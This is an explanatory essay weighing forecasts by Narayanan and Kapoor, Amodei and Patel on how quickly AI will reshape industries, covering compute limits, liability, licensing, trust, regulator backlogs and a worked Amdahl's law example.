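There seems to be little evidence yet that start-ups built around AI are displacing older firms. Kim and Koning's research on how such start-ups are organised doesn't show whether they win more customers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "AI rollups", in which investors buy ordinary businesses such as dental practices and accounting firms and rebuild them around AI. They say it is too early to tell whether this will work.

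Even much better firms would need years to take over an industry. Suppose they start with 1% of sales in an industry that isn't growing. They would reach half the market in just over five and a half years if their sales doubled every year, or in almost ten if their sales grew by 50% a year. Established companies may reorganise sooner if they see customers leaving, so competition could shorten the lag even before the new firms become large.

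### Equipment, liability, licences and trust

A new company that replaces an old one still needs computing power. More capable AI could write software that gets more out of existing chips, but data centres would still take a long time to build.

Uncertainty about adoption makes the shortage of equipment worse. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year from $10 billion at the start of 2026, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, but with fivefold growth it would reach $250 billion. Amodei says that committing to buy $1 trillion of computing power a year would bankrupt the company even if revenue reached $800 billion. He therefore has to buy less than he might need, even though he thinks extremely capable AI could arrive within one or two years. If demand exceeds what he has bought, some customers will have to wait.

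Better AI would reduce a hospital's liability risk by making fewer mistakes, but someone would still be liable for the mistakes it did make. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American Medical Association surveys in which 11% of doctors in 2023 and 12% in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The surveys predate today's models, so they can't show whether liability or the quality of the answers held doctors back.

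Licensing rules change only when governments act. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising have become obvious. Governments can sometimes move faster when enough is at stake, but Amodei notes that getting Covid vaccines to everyone still took a year and a half.

Rapid progress could make it harder for users to build trust. Suppose a hospital wants a year of trial results from a model before relying on it. Several recent models were available for only 12 to 18 months, so the hospital could use such a model for at most six months after the trial. It would have to accept some evidence from older models, or run a model that nobody can withdraw.

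More capable AI may also bring little benefit where people use it to compete with each other. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage. Unlike a lag, this problem doesn't go away with time.

### A one-week stage before a one-year stage

Suppose a company takes six months to develop a medical device, and a regulator then takes a year to approve it. AI cuts the development time to one week.

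| | Before AI | With AI | If development took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 26 weeks | 1 week | 0 weeks |
| Approval | 52 weeks | 52 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Total | 78 weeks | 53 weeks | 52 weeks |

Development is 26 times as fast, but the whole process is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even a perfect AI developer could save only one more week. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which Amodei also mentions. If a stage takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the whole process becomes

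1/(1 − p + p/k)

times as fast. Here p is one third and k is 26, which gives 1.47.

AI can still make the benefits arrive more suddenly. Suppose several companies start developing products at the same time, and each product then takes exactly a year to be approved. If development takes three to nine months without AI, the products reach customers over a period of six months. If AI cuts every development time to about a week, the products all arrive at nearly the same time, because approval delays each one equally.

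The regulator may not keep up, though. Suppose five companies each used to submit two devices a year, and the regulator can approve ten a year. If each company now submits one a week, the regulator receives 260 in the first year and ends it with 250 still waiting, which would take 25 years to clear at that rate. Companies would probably submit only their best designs, and the regulator could use AI to work faster. But if it doesn't speed up enough, better AI makes the wait for approval longer, and much longer for some products than for others.

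### Observations that would favour each side

Slow results today are consistent with both views. Better evidence will come once independent tests show that an AI can do a whole job for less than a person's wage. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to detect when AI agents cross such thresholds using their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents. They accept that crossing one would challenge their thesis more strongly.

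Patel's view would gain support if large companies in ordinary industries gave such an AI whole jobs within months. If most companies still used it for only a few tasks five years later, Narayanan and Kapoor would look right. A lag of one or two years would be closest to Amodei's forecast.

A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* says Narayanan would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025–26. Such an assistant would mainly be evidence about how soon capable AI arrives, because a company could have one and still take years to reorganise.

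Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly improving its own design. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to this. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "is starting to happen across the industry". Even if he is right, recursive self-improvement would test their view of adoption only if companies and regulators also started to move faster.

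Comparing industries would help identify which barriers matter. If a new model performed equally well on tests of software and medical work but raised output quickly only in software, liability and licensing would be likely causes of the difference. If medical output rose just as quickly under existing rules, those barriers would matter less than Narayanan and Kapoor think.
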